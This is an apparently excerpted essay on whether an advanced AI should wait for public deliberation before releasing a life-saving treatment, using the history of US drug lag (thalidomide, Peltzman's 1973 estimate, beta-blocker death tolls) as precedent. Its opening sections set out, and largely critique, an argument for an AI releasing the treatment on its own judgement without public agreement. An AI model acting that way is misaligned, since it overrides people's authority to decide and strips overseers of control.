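# The costs of delay objection and the drug-lag precedent

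## The objection and the terms it uses

Some people hold that an advanced AI should wait for societies to talk through new moral and practical choices before it acts on them. The costs of delay objection is that people suffer and die during the talking. The cost of delay here means the benefits lost because something useful arrives later than it could have. There is no track record of AIs that waited, so critics rely on older cases in which researchers have estimated this loss. The main one is the American controversy over drug lag, which is how much later a useful medicine reaches one country than another, or than it would under lighter rules.

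Suppose an AI designs a treatment that slows ageing. People disagree about who should get it first, what would happen to pensions and to jobs that only open up when somebody retires, and whether a much longer life is a good thing to aim at. The AI predicts, with 90% confidence, that the public would approve the treatment after two years of debate. During those two years, people will die who would have lived longer with it. Should the AI release the treatment now, or wait?

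### The argument in steps

The case for releasing it now goes roughly like this:

1. The treatment would prevent a great many deaths and a great deal of illness.
2. Waiting two years loses part of that benefit for good, because nobody can compensate the dead later.
3. The public would very probably approve at the end of the debate, so the debate will very probably not change the decision.
4. Deaths from holding back a good treatment matter as much as deaths from releasing a bad one.
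5. Whatever else the wait would buy, such as a chance to catch a mistake or a decision that people accept as their own, is worth less than the lives it costs.
6. Therefore the AI should not wait.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and the history of drug regulation is useful mainly for testing factual claims. Premise 4 is a disputed moral claim. Pearce (2026) defends a similar claim in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a commentary on medical research. He argues that review boards prevent the visible harm of a patient injured in a trial, and in doing so tolerate the invisible harm of a patient who dies before the treatment arrives. He is responding to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held in 1969 that society should never sacrifice the welfare of research participants for collective benefit. If Jonas is right, deaths that someone causes can't simply be weighed against deaths that someone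 fails to prevent.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. A 90% forecast of approval still leaves a 10% chance of rejection, and because it is about opinion, it leaves open whether the treatment is safe. Debates also tend to end in conditions. The public might approve the treatment for adults but not for children, or only once poorer countries can get it at the same price. An AI that released the treatment without conditions because it predicted approval would then have made the wrong decision, even though its forecast was correct. The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the hardest of the five to find evidence for.

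### What "should not wait" could mean

The conclusion covers three policies that people often confuse. The first is faster deliberation, in which the public still decides but takes three months instead of two years. The second is provisional use, which lets people who want the treatment take it while the debate continues, under rules that a public body has set and can withdraw. The third and most drastic is for the AI to release the treatment on its own judgement, without public agreement.

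The three policies need different amounts of argument. Faster deliberation follows almost directly from premises 1 and 2, as long as hurrying doesn't make the decision worse. Provisional use needs further assumptions: that people can stop the treatment, that its effects stay mostly with the volunteers, and that early use doesn't settle the debate by accident. The last assumption could fail because it would be very hard to take a life-extending drug away from a million people already on it. Acting without agreement needs premises 3 and 5 at full strength, plus the claim that neither of the milder policies would recover most of the loss. A large cost of delay is a reason to shorten the delay, but it doesn't yet settle who gets to decide.

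Pearce uses some of the strongest language in this debate. He calls the present system of ethics approval "a choice that kills people" and asserts, without citing a study, that for every life regulators save by blocking bad drugs, thousands of people die for lack of good ones. Yet he asks for a form of provisional use, in which patients with terminal diagnoses would set their own threshold of risk and independent monitors would keep the power to stop a dangerous trial. That gives the people affected more say, so it offers little support to an AI that proceeds without asking them.

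### Predicted verdicts and the long reflection

A predicted verdict is an AI's forecast of what a society would decide after proper deliberation, as opposed to what it has decided. The idea of acting on one goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004). In his first example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which is box B. He proposes that an AI work out what all of humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wish we were and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they agree, and would not have to wait for people to arrive at them on their own. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."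 He mentions ageing and death as a background rule of nature that he would like to see replaced.

Citing Yudkowsky in favour of releasing the treatment is harder than it seems. He wanted the AI to be slow to act on a predicted "yes" and quick to heed a predicted "no". It was to give less weight to forecasts that were less certain or that depended on longer chains of education and argument. Where the course of humanity is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for the actual decision. He was stricter about human friends, though he thought different precautions apply to AIs. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. By these standards, a 90% forecast that people would say yes, but only after two years of argument, is probably too weak a basis for such a large and specific intervention.

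Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky downgraded the rules about "yes" and "no" to ones the AI might or might not start with, because he worried that they would make bad initial choices too hard to undo. Someone who favours release can also argue that the public might look back in horror at two years of avoidable deaths, in which case the predicted "no" is a no to waiting. The asymmetry only helps if people agree on what counts as leaving things alone, and it's not obvious that letting people age and die as they do now qualifies.

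The opposite idea is the "long reflection", which the philosopher William MacAskill had proposed by 2018. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, restated it in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted at the head of *For A Deep Reflection*. Ord argues that once humanity has made itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, it can take its time to work out which future it wants. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. The case for waiting is that some choices, such as what to do with the resources of the universe, may be impossible to reverse. Keeping a choice open until people know more has value, which economists call option value.

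The reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose would begin only after the great dangers have passed, and it concerns irreversible projects on an enormous scale. They are not proposing to hold back medicines, and someone could favour the reflection and still want the ageing treatment next week. The conflict arises when people apply the rule of waiting to ordinary improvements as well as to the settlement of galaxies, or when they count the treatment itself as irreversible. There is a case for counting it, since a society whose oldest members stay alive and in office might find it difficult to change course.

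### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the standing that gives people reason to accept a decision or decision-maker even when they disagree. A candidate who concedes an election accepts the result even if she thinks the voters chose badly. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) describe the underlying question as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is in fact justified. An AI could be legitimate in only the descriptive sense if people obeyed it gladly although it had no right to decide for them.

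Legitimacy also differs from being right, and philosophers disagree about how the two are related. John Rawls thought that institutions can be legitimate without being just, but that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks that either can exist without the other, so a state that imposes a just social order in the wrong way is still illegitimate. His position implies that an AI could release exactly the ageing treatment the public would have chosen and still wrong people by the way it did so. Theories that base authority on how well it serves the people under it, such as Joseph Raz's, make it easier to justify the AI's releasing the treatment.

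Predicted verdicts have the same difficulty as election polls. If a very good poll on the eve of an election gives one candidate a 99% chance of winning, nobody swears that candidate in that night, because a forecast doesn't give them the claim on opposing voters that winning the vote would. The obvious reply is that waiting a day for an election causes hardly any deaths, so the comparison leaves out the harm from delay that the objection is about.

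### How a drug reaches the US market

A new drug starts in the laboratory, with tests on cells and animals. Tens of thousands of candidate substances enter this process, according to *Drug Approval*, a case study by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that licenses medicines. The early work takes three to six years, trials in people take another six to seven, and the FDA's review takes six to twelve months.

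Before the first human trial the company must send the agency its animal data and study plans, and the agency has 30 days to object. Three phases of trials follow, for which the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures:

| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a tolerable dose and the common side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
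| 2 | Gather early evidence on benefit and more on safety | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Show whether the drug helps, and detect rarer harms | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

About six or seven in a hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases (the product of the figures in the last column).

The company then applies for approval. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their part of the file, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official decides. Reviewing a complete application takes six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. For difficult cases, the agency may convene an advisory committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative and hears public comments.

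For decades the FDA wanted at least two convincing trials, the second to check that the first was not a fluke. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy announced that one would be the default (AP, 2026). The agency had already cleared roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study over the previous five years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017. The new default may not have lasted, because it first appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the agency's later leadership backtracked on policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

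These timings matter because "FDA delay" can mean either the months officials spend reviewing a finished application or the years of trials required before one can be submitted. Officials can review an application faster without learning less about the drug, but shortening the trials means learning less about whether it works, and most drugs that enter trials never make it through them.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

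A regulator who has to decide about a drug can go wrong in two ways:

| | The drug would help patients | The drug is harmful or useless |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator lets it through** | Right decision | Wrongful approval (type I error) |
| **The regulator holds it back** | Wrongful delay (type II error) | Right decision |

Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, define the errors similarly, as a false positive and a false negative. "Wrongful" here describes the outcome, not anyone's conduct. An official who refuses a drug because the data are still immature may be responding correctly to the evidence, but the refusal is still a wrongful delay if the drug turns out to work.

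With a given amount of evidence, a regulator can usually reduce the risk of approving a bad drug only by accepting a higher risk of rejecting a good one. The usual statistical standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Pearce cites an analysis that put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, because patients who will soon die lose little by trying a drug that fails and a lot by missing one that works. A regulator applying the same reasoning would be stricter with an ageing treatment, since many of the people taking it would be healthy and have decades to lose.

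Critics of the FDA argue that its officials predictably err toward delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an advocacy piece hostile to the agency, gives the example of an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills Tommy, reporters interview his parents and Congress holds hearings. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug existed. Critics call people who die this second way the invisible graveyard. They add that wrongful approvals tend to be corrected as injuries and complaints accumulate, but nothing comparable happens after a wrongful delay. The piece quotes Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months. By his account, his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to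 sign, for fear of how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

That is one former official's recollection, and the wider evidence is mixed. Among the studies Forrest and colleagues reviewed, one linked media coverage and wealthy patient groups to faster reviews, so the people waiting are not always invisible. Several found that when the agency disagreed with its advisory committees, it was usually more cautious than they were. But another, covering 2010 to 2021, found that the agency approved drugs more often than the committees recommended.

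### Why drug approval is the usual precedent

Delays in drug approval have been measured more closely than delays in almost any other form of public decision-making. Approval is a public procedure that has run for decades, and each application has a submission date and a decision date. Researchers can also compare countries, because the same drug often reaches them on different dates. Pearce cites a study of 242 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. China had approved just under half of them, with a median lag of 1,004 days. Ten of the 15 studies in Forrest and colleagues' review used the speed of approval as their main outcome.

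Converting days of delay into deaths requires estimates of how many patients had the disease, how much the drug helped them and how many would have received it. Pearce also cites an estimate that late access to two cancer drugs, ipilimumab and abiraterone, led to the loss of more than 30,000 life-years in Europe, a life-year being one year of life for one person. Part of the delay came from the European regulator, and part came afterwards from barriers to reimbursement in individual countries. A quicker regulator would not have removed the second part.

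The precedent also fits the AI case imperfectly. Most of the time in drug approval is spent finding out whether a drug works, while the two years in the ageing example are spent deciding whether people want what it does. Forrest and colleagues point out that the FDA's decisions also involve value judgements. But the advisory committee is the part of the process most like a public debate, and the share of newly approved drugs that went before one fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The drug record is therefore better evidence about the harm from delays for testing than about the harm from delays for public debate.

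## The 1962 US drug law and the first estimate of what it cost

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It left roughly 8,000 babies worldwide with missing or malformed limbs and may have killed another 5,000 to 7,000 in the womb, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer refused to approve it. Publicity about thalidomide helped push a stricter drug law through Congress in 1962. A decade later, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to weigh the law's costs against its benefits.

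### How thalidomide revived a stalled bill

Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for a month when she received the application to sell thalidomide from William S. Merrell, which held the American licence. The 1938 drug law let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought Merrell had submitted testimonials instead of clinical data. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage on thalidomide, and she asked Merrell to prove that the drug would not harm a fetus either. She turned the application down four times. Merrell withdrew it on the fifth attempt, after reports of birth defects came from Europe and Australia.

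Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says Kelsey had to show that the drug was unsafe, but in May 1961 she told Merrell that the burden of proof lay with the applicant. *History of Federal Regulation*, a chronicle hostile to the FDA, attributes the outcome more to bureaucratic delay than to investigation, on the grounds that officials did not suspect birth defects. That seems unfair to Kelsey, who had asked about the drug's effects on the fetus months before the reports of birth defects arrived. Still, the delay helped, because evidence accumulated in countries where the drug was already on sale while she held out.

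Some Americans still took thalidomide, because the 1938 law exempted drugs that doctors were supposedly investigating. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors. Some 20,000 patients took them, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and no law required the doctors to tell them that the drug was experimental. Ten babies were born with deformities caused by these tablets. UChicago Medicine puts the total number of such births in the US at 17.

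Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. His bill would have made companies license new patents to competitors after three years for a royalty of about 8%. It would also have required proof that drugs work. The bill had stalled by July 1962, when his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. Congress dropped the patent and pricing provisions and passed the rest unanimously in October.

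### What the law changed

The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments required companies to show, using well-controlled studies, that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to send the FDA its animal results and its plans for the trials, and participants had to consent. A new drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The FDA also gained control over advertising claims for prescription drugs.

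Before the 1962 law required proof of efficacy, officials already weighed effectiveness informally because, as one commissioner told Congress, judging drugs on safety alone would have removed insulin from the market. But formal proof takes far more work. Seidman gives the page counts of applications from one company, Parke-Davis: 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

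Critics find it odd that thalidomide led to an efficacy requirement. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, and Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* both point out that thalidomide's problem was safety and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. Thalidomide did calm people and settle their stomachs, so an efficacy test would not have stopped it.

This objection is strong against the efficacy requirement but weak against the rest of the law. Under the old rules, a company had been able to distribute thalidomide to 20,000 people as research, with hardly any supervision. A drug also went on the market by default if a reviewer failed to object in time, and Seidman thinks it unwise to rely on every reviewer being as stubborn as Kelsey.

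### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman, of the University of Chicago, published his study in 1973. He first asked how many new drugs would have appeared if Congress had not changed the law. He counted only new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active chemical nobody had marketed before. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted each year's number from three variables, chiefly the size of the prescription market two years earlier. He used market size because a bigger market encourages more research, and the two-year lag because developing a drug took about that long at the time.

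Peltzman's equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay by critics of the FDA. The actual average was 16, and Peltzman attributed the entire gap of about 25 drugs a year to the amendments. The average before the law was also in the low forties (Henninger gives 43).

Losing those 25 drugs would have done little harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been tricking doctors into prescribing useless drugs, the doctors would have found out and demand would have dropped over the next few years. He compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He also checked ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the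 law.

The last step was to put a price on the loss, using what economists call consumer surplus. If a patient would pay up to $10 for a course of pills that costs $4, she gains $6 by buying it, and she loses that $6 if the pills never reach the market. Peltzman estimated demand curves for new drugs under the old and new rules and measured the difference in surplus between them. Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, quotes his results:

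| Effect of the amendments | Consumers' gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| Fewer new drugs | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less money wasted on ineffective new drugs | Gain of under $100 million |
| Higher prices for existing drugs, which faced less competition | Loss of $50 million |
| **Net effect** | **Loss of $250–350 million, about 6% of drug sales** |

Peltzman concluded that consumers would be better off under the rules that applied before 1962.

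This sum doesn't include deaths or injuries. A medicine that saves lives counts only for what buyers were willing to spend on it, and the doctors who choose prescription drugs don't pay for them. Peltzman treated safety separately, weighing the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from getting major advances later. Seidman calls that part highly speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented or how many breakthroughs it had delayed. Peltzman himself thought it had not done much of either so far. He still thought the public would probably gain by accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

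A year earlier James Jondrow, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin, had reached the opposite conclusion, that the law's benefits comfortably exceeded its costs. The two men roughly agreed on how common ineffective drugs had been before 1962, but Jondrow did not count the loss from new drugs that the law prevented. Whether the law helped or hurt consumers therefore depends almost entirely on how many drugs it prevented and what they would have been worth.

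### Did the law cause the fall?

FDA officials told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had started before the law. Peltzman's four-year averages show little sign of this. They were 39, 42 and 44 new drugs a year in the periods up to 1962, then 17 and 15 in the next two. But a fall that began partway through 1959 to 1962 might not appear in that period's average. According to Seidman, Peltzman had noticed an earlier decline himself and allowed for it by tying the number of new drugs to the growth of the market.

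*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) identified a more serious weakness in the equation. It modelled only demand, so anything else that changed after 1962 contributed to the gap that Peltzman attributed to the law. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies might have done much of that testing anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thalidomide must have frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

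FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt preferred the explanation about easy discoveries. He pointed out that new drugs had also become scarcer in England, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply. Grabowski replied that those countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide, though less than the United States had. He also argued that drug companies sell across borders, so a law that makes research less profitable in a major market will reduce launches elsewhere too. American firms accounted for 38% to 47% of British prescription drug sales from 1962 to 1974.

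### Britain as a comparison

To separate the law from everything else, researchers needed a country that had gone through the same scientific changes and the same scare without adopting the same law. Grabowski and colleagues chose Britain. It introduced safety reviews before marketing in 1963, roughly what the United States had had since 1938, but did not formally require proof of efficacy until 1971. They counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home, and divided by what the industry had spent on research about five years earlier:

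| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, US | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. So new drugs were becoming harder to find in both countries, and an additional factor was lowering productivity in the United States. British productivity then dropped steeply after 1970, as one would expect if the new British law had a similar effect.

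To estimate how much the American law contributed, they assumed that without it US productivity would have declined at the British rate of about 15% a year. On that assumption, regulation raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 over the following decade, which was more than a third of the total rise in cost.

They meant this as a low estimate. It attributes none of the British decline to regulation, although Britain's own safety reviews and the American law probably caused some of it. But they had British figures for only two years before 1962. If those years were unusually good, they could distort the comparison, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact multiple.

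If the law caused only part of the gap, Peltzman's losses from missing drugs and higher prices shrink in proportion, while the saving on ineffective drugs stays the same. On his figures, consumers break even if the law caused roughly a quarter of the gap. If it caused a third, they still lose, but by $17–50 million a year instead of $250–350 million. This is only a rough guide, because a share of the rise in costs isn't the same as a share of the missing drugs. Peltzman may well have been right that consumers lost on the items he counted, but he probably overstated the loss.

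### Were the missing drugs worth having?

The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady and that only trivial ones had disappeared. Whether the number held steady depends on which list of important drugs one uses. Grabowski reproduces four government lists, drawn up between 1971 and 1974. The 1971 list averages 14.5 drugs a year for the eight years up to 1962 and 9.1 for the eight years after, while the 1974 list averages 4.4 and 4.3. For 1959 alone, the lists range from 4 important drugs to 21. Even the 1971 list shows a fall of only 37%, against about 60% for new drugs in general, so minor drugs seem to have declined more.

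Sales figures suggest that the law did not mainly keep trivial drugs off the market. If it had, the new drugs that were still approved should have been more successful on average, but Peltzman found that a typical new drug won about 0.1% of prescriptions both before and after 1962. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the 1973 hearing, was unimpressed by this kind of evidence. He cited a frequently prescribed drug that most experts thought doctors should hardly use at all.

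The 1962 law also required the FDA to review drugs already on sale. Nightingale (1981), in *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, describes a review of the effectiveness of every new drug introduced between 1938 and 1962, which was almost complete when he wrote. By 1984 the FDA had completed action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about three in ten, not effective. This figure and Peltzman's 10% could both be right, because companies had also been launching new combinations and reformulations of old chemicals, about 300 a year by Peltzman's count, compared with 42 new chemicals. Most of the failures may have been among those products, while nearly all the new chemicals worked. Removing the ineffective products was still a benefit of the law, but Peltzman's sum did not include it because it dealt with new drugs.

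McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, criticized Peltzman's method of detecting useless drugs. If one doctor prescribes a new drug too eagerly and then gives it up, while a cautious colleague starts late and then prescribes it often, total demand stays level. Peltzman's test then shows no waste, although better information could have prevented both doctors' mistakes. Peltzman accepted the point in principle but denied that it changed his main result. Grabowski thought such questions of valuation mattered less than whether the law had caused the fall in new drugs.

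### Drugs that nobody developed

At the 1973 hearing, Nelson repeatedly asked Peltzman to name one significant drug that patients could get in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but protested that he was not a pharmacologist. He added that his case depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed because of the law. Nelson replied that without examples the study was "totally useless".

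This kind of study cannot supply what Nelson asked for. A drug that nobody developed has no name and no trial results, and nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. A before-and-after comparison can estimate how many such drugs there were, if the forecast is sound, but it cannot show what they would have treated, so people can imagine either a cure for cancer or another sleeping pill. Seidman reports that an economist on a government review panel thought it "impossible on the available evidence to draw firm judgments" about the law's overall effect on consumers. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) examined a 2017 easing of the rules for generic drugs, where the extra products are copies of medicines that doctors already know.

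The comparison also can't separate the effects of the law's parts on the number of new drugs, because Congress introduced proof of efficacy, control of trials and compulsory approval at the same time. Someone could accept Peltzman's whole estimate and still want to keep the trial controls that would have protected Merrell's 20,000 patients. Grabowski himself suggested a gradual release, in which selected doctors would prescribe a drug earlier than the rules allowed and record what happened.

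Most of the loss Peltzman estimated comes from drugs that were never introduced, rather than from drugs that were delayed. In the example of the ageing treatment, the drug already exists and a two-year debate would postpone its benefits. His estimate is relevant to that case only if a general rule of waiting would discourage people from developing the next treatment, as it might when a company has to recoup its research costs. To measure the harm from delay itself, researchers needed drugs that patients elsewhere were already taking. The pharmacologist William Wardell was collecting examples in Britain.

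## Beta-blockers and deaths attributed to late approval

Wardell, of the University of Rochester, compared the dates on which new drugs went on sale in Britain and the United States. He began publishing the results in 1973, and in 1975 he and his colleague Louis Lasagna expanded them into a book. Their phrase for the gap, the "drug lag", became the name of the controversy. The most quoted death toll in that controversy, 100,000, is attributed to the late approval of beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs.

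### Counting drugs in two countries

Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, covered 180 new drugs in nine fields of medicine, from 1962 to the end of 1971:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale in both countries that arrived here first | 43 (by 2.8 years on average) | 25 (by 2.4 years) |
| Drug-years of earlier availability | 120 | 59 |
| Drugs on sale only here | 77 | 21 |
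| Drug-years of exclusive availability | 256 | 68 |

A drug-year is one drug on sale for one year in only one of the two countries. The remaining 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year.

The public heard about the study through Time's *The Drug Lag*, which misdated one figure. It said American doctors lacked 77 drugs at the beginning of the decade, but that was the total by the end of 1971. Other countries besides Britain were also ahead of the United States. According to Wardell's 1979 article *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, the United States was the 51st country to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve co-trimoxazole, an important antibacterial.

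A count like this gives a life-saving antibiotic the same weight as a slightly different water tablet. It also can't show who was responsible for a gap, since the manufacturer may have decided not to apply. Britain's lead may have exposed its patients to more injuries, but Wardell and Lasagna found only three drugs sold in Britain alone that had serious toxicity problems, and they judged the damage small in each case. A fourth, the beta-blocker practolol, left the British market at the end of the year their book came out.

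They also made an early attempt to estimate the deaths caused by a lag. For five years, British doctors had a benzodiazepine approved as a sleeping pill and American doctors did not. Benzodiazepines are much safer in overdose than barbiturates. Using poisoning reports, they estimated that sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths in the United States over a period of that length. In New Zealand a benzodiazepine had taken a third of the market, so perhaps a third of the American deaths, about 1,200, were avoidable. But Valium and Librium, both benzodiazepines, were already on sale in the United States, though neither was approved as a sleeping pill. The same complication affects the much larger claims about beta-blockers.

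### Beta-blockers in Britain and the United States

Beta-blockers dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, so that it beats more slowly and with less force. British doctors could prescribe propranolol from 1965. The FDA let it in three years later, but approved its uses one at a time:

| Drug and use | US approval |
|---|---|
| Propranolol for certain heart-rhythm disorders and two rarer conditions | 1968 |
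| Propranolol for angina (chest pain when the heart is short of blood) | 1973 |
| Propranolol for high blood pressure | After mid-1975, and by 1978 |
| Propranolol for migraine | 1979 |
| Timolol for preventing deaths after a heart attack | November 1981 |

The later dates for propranolol come from Tabarrok's *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, which puts the angina approval in 1978 as well. But Wardell and Lasagna, writing closer to the event, recorded it in 1973.

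By the early 1970s, Britain had several beta-blockers besides propranolol. In the United States, the FDA temporarily stopped large trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol because the others were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. Wardell and Lasagna thought this was out of proportion, since doctors already prescribed oestrogens and the tuberculosis drug isoniazid, which also cause cancers in animals.

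Popular accounts often get the American dates wrong. Econlib gives 1976 as the year beta-blockers arrived, and a Townhall column by the economist Walter Williams (2011) gives 1981 as the year the FDA approved the first one. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, had been on sale in the United States since 1968. Once a drug is on sale, US doctors may prescribe it for any purpose, though its manufacturer may not advertise uses that the FDA hasn't approved.

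### Where "100,000 deaths" comes from

Every version of the claim comes from multiplying the number of lives the drug would save in a year by the number of years it was late.

The figure of 10,000 lives a year comes from Wardell, who used it in a published reply to the FDA's commissioner in 1978 and again in a 1979 article. In the article, he estimated that practolol would save "at least 10,000 lives a year" if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients, but he did not show the calculation. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, the lawyer Sam Kazman quotes the 1978 reply next to what he calls a ten-year delay, from 1967 to 1976. Multiplying the two gives 100,000 lives. The *Wall Street Journal* had published that total well before Kazman wrote, in a November 1981 editorial headed "100,000 Killed".

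Williams reaches the same total differently. In his account, the FDA boasted in 1981 that its newly approved beta-blocker might save up to 17,000 lives a year, so as many as 100,000 people "might have died" since the mid-1970s. That total is about six times 17,000. Multiplying by seven gives 119,000, the number that *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (2014), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, credits to Lasagna. In a later column for The Daily Signal, Williams dropped the "might have" and counted the 100,000 as part of the invisible graveyard.

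The figure of 17,000 is doubtful. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) gives the FDA's estimate as 6,500 to 10,000, citing a news report from the month of the approval. An official at the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, which had just stopped a trial of propranolol early because the drug was working so well, also gave a figure of at least 6,500. Time's *Hope after heart attacks*, which quotes him, adds that about 350,000 Americans survived a heart attack each year and about 10% of them died within twelve months, which is roughly 35,000 deaths. Saving 6,500 to 10,000 people would mean preventing 19% to 29% of those deaths. Saving 17,000 would mean preventing almost half, which seems too many for this kind of drug unless the figure includes deaths in later years.

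### When the clock should start

Beta-blockers went on sale in Europe as treatments for angina, high blood pressure and disordered heart rhythm. In 1967 nobody had shown that they kept heart attack survivors alive. Gieringer, citing Wardell, dates the first clinical evidence of that to 1974. Wardell thought that trials had definitely shown the effect by 1977. The timolol study on which the FDA based its approval came out in April 1981. The death toll depends heavily on which of these dates one picks:

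| Period counted as delay | Lives per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1976, Kazman's ten years | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Mid-1970s to 1981, as in Williams | 17,000 | About 100,000 |
| 1974–1981, from the first evidence | 6,500–10,000 | 45,000–70,000 |
| 1977–1981, from Wardell's "definitely shown" | 6,500–10,000 | 26,000–40,000 |
| April to November 1981, from the timolol study | 6,500–10,000 | 4,000–5,800 |

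(Gieringer worked out the third and fifth totals; the fourth applies his method to the later starting date.)

Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* mixes up the dates. It attributes about 30,000 deaths to the three-year lag between British and American approval of propranolol. Those three years preceded the drug's American launch in 1968, but the toll matches Wardell's figure of 10,000 deaths a year, which was for heart attack patients. No trial had yet shown that propranolol reduced deaths among those patients, and the FDA was not approving it for that use.

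There is still a reasonable case for the earlier dates. A drug that prevents deaths does so before anyone has proved it, and some heart attack survivors in Britain would have been living longer because they took beta-blockers for angina. An estimate of how many people would have lived under different rules should therefore include some of those years. But a count meant to show whether officials held back a drug they had good reason to release can't start before there was evidence that the drug prevented deaths. The last row is also the closest match to the ageing treatment, which already exists. If the annual figure is right, a delay of that kind still led to thousands of deaths in seven months.

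All these totals assume that every suitable patient would have started treatment on the first day, but doctors were much slower. Nineteen years after the timolol approval, UCSF's *Wider use of beta blockers after heart attacks could save thousands* (2000) was still urging them to prescribe beta-blockers to more patients who could benefit. Any American doctor convinced by the trials of the 1970s could also have prescribed propranolol. Gieringer admits this in a footnote, but replies that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. But Tabarrok himself cites a survey in which 56% of cancer patients had received a drug for a use the FDA had not approved. Approval would probably have sped up adoption, because the company could then have advertised the use, but the lack of approval can explain only part of the estimated loss.

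### Practolol's injuries

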